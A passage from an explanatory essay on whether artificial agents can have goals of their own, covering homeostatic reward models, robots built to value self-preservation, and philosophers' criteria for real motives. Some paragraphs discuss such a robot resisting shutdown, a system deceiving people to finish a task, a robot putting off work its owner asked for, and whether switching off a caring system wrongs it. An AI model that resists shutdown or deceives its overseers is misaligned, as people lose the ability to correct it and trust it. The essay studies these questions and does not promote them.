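Here hᵢ is the present value of one internal condition, such as energy, hᵢ\* is its set point, and the sum covers all the conditions. The numbers m and n determine how sharply drive rises as the distance grows. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces drive:

reward = D(before) − D(after)

Keramati and Gutkin find that the formula fits several facts about animals when n is larger than m and both are above 1. With n = 4 and m = 2, for example, a snack that adds one unit of energy has the following effects:

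| State of the animal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units short of energy | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 unit short of energy | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 unit short of energy, 2 units short of water | 4.12 | 4 | 0.12 |
| Energy already at its set point | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The same snack is worth five times as much to the hungrier animal, almost nothing to an animal that is mainly thirsty, and has negative value for one that has had enough. The value of food or water in this simulation follows from the state of the simulated body, whereas in Singh and colleagues' simulation the designers searched for a suitable penalty for being thirsty.

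An agent that learns from this reward can also act before a deviation occurs. In one experiment, animals received a signal each day before an injection of alcohol, which lowered their body temperature. Over eight days the drop gradually disappeared. On the ninth day they received the signal without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal, so they had learned to warm themselves in advance. Keramati and Gutkin found that a simulated agent learned to do the same, because warming itself early kept its temperature closer to the set point.

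They also prove that seeking reward is equivalent to keeping the body stable, provided that later rewards count for less than earlier ones. Without this discounting, the total reward depends only on the first and last states. Suppose an agent is 3 units from its set point and its drive equals that distance. Going straight to the set point produces a total reward of 3. Moving away until the distance is 8 and then returning produces −5 and then 8, which also adds up to 3, even though the detour might kill an animal. If a reward one step later counts for 90 per cent as much, the detour is worth −5 + 0.9 × 8 = 2.2, which is less than the 3 from the direct route.

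These agents have something much closer to hunger than a planner's derived goals are. They tend to seek food whenever their energy falls, whatever the task, and stop when they have enough. In this sense, a designer can program a drive.

People who hold the enactive view would probably not accept that a simulated agent of this kind cares about anything. If a programmer changes its set point for body temperature from 37°C to 20°C, the agent will learn to keep itself at 20°C, and the program will run as well as before. A mammal that regulated its body to 20°C would soon die. The mammal's set point has to suit its body, but the programmer can give the agent any set point. A programmer could add a rule that the agent "dies" at 20°C, but that temperature would also be a number the programmer chose.

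### Robots that can come to harm

A physical robot could really be harmed. In 2019 the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building machines that regulate their own condition much as organisms do. They noted that researchers usually define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals but leave open whose goals they are. They argued that a robot should have self-preservation as a goal of its own, and that soft materials could make its body vulnerable. A soft skin full of sensors can tear, and the robot can detect the damage. Man and Damasio thought such a machine might acquire something equivalent to feelings, which would help it evaluate what it does.

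Such a robot would pass the set-point test. If its designers chose a temperature at which its materials melted, reaching it would ruin the robot. Di Paolo might still object that damage to its skin need not affect the rest of it, and that its parts would continue to exist even if it did nothing. A version that had to move and find oil to keep its joints from seizing up would be more like his overheating robot. Jaeger would probably reject both machines, since neither manufactures itself.

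Di Paolo's own example requires less than much of the theory behind it, since his robot doesn't grow its own motors or processors. If mutual dependence between skills, heat and energy is enough to make the robot care, then a living body isn't necessary, and engineers could build such a system. They would have to do so by building a machine whose continued working depended on what it did, rather than by specifying an objective.

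Man and Damasio's proposal would also give a robot the kind of survival motive that LeCun and Zador thought machines lacked. Unlike a coffee robot, a robot that learns from its own need for energy and repair has a reason to protect itself whether or not it is doing a task. Whether it would resist being switched off depends on whether a shutdown would disturb the conditions it regulates. A robot that cooled safely and kept its charge while off might not resist.

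### Would it behave any differently?

Whether a system's motive is real is a separate question from what the system will do. The table below applies Butlin's and Di Paolo's accounts to the same cases. Neither discusses every case, so some entries are inferences from their criteria.

| Case | Goals of its own, by Butlin's criteria? | Goals of its own, by Di Paolo's criteria? |
|---|---|---|
| A planner with a goal and a world model written by programmers | No | No |
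| A network trained by reinforcement learning | Yes | No |
| A second network trained to copy the first one's moves | No | No |
| Swampman, on his first day | No | Yes |
| A robot whose skills, heat and energy depend on each other | Yes, if it learns from the results of its actions | Yes |

The systems in the second and third rows could make identical moves in every situation covered by the copying. Swampman would behave exactly as Davidson would have. The first row matters most for safety because both criteria deny the planner any goals of its own, yet Omohundro's argument, which does not depend on whether the planner cares, applies most directly to it.

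The Quanta Magazine essay goes beyond the enactive argument when it concludes that people need not fear AIs developing a will to live and tricking or destroying them to avoid shutdown. Di Paolo may be right that a disembodied system can't have a will to live, but such a system could still deceive people to complete a task. The essay makes an exception for systems that people tell to behave this way, but that exception is too narrow if a machine can work out for itself that deception would help it do what it was told.

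The nature of a motive can still affect behaviour in new circumstances. If the rules of a game change, a network that is still learning from reward can adjust, while one trained only to copy old moves cannot detect that they have stopped working. Di Paolo's robot would put off tiring work regardless of what its owner had asked for. These differences come from how the systems learn and what they need to keep going, which engineers can investigate without first agreeing on whether the systems really want anything.

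Whether the motive is real matters more directly for how people ought to treat the system. *Desire homuncularism*, the abstract of a talk, argues that a system which really cares about something plausibly has interests and rudimentary welfare. Switching it off against its wishes might then wrong it, whereas switching off a thermostat could not wrong the thermostat. The abstract also suggests that a system indifferent to its goals seems more like a tool. That is a reasonable view of what people owe the system, but not a reasonable guide to how dangerous it is.
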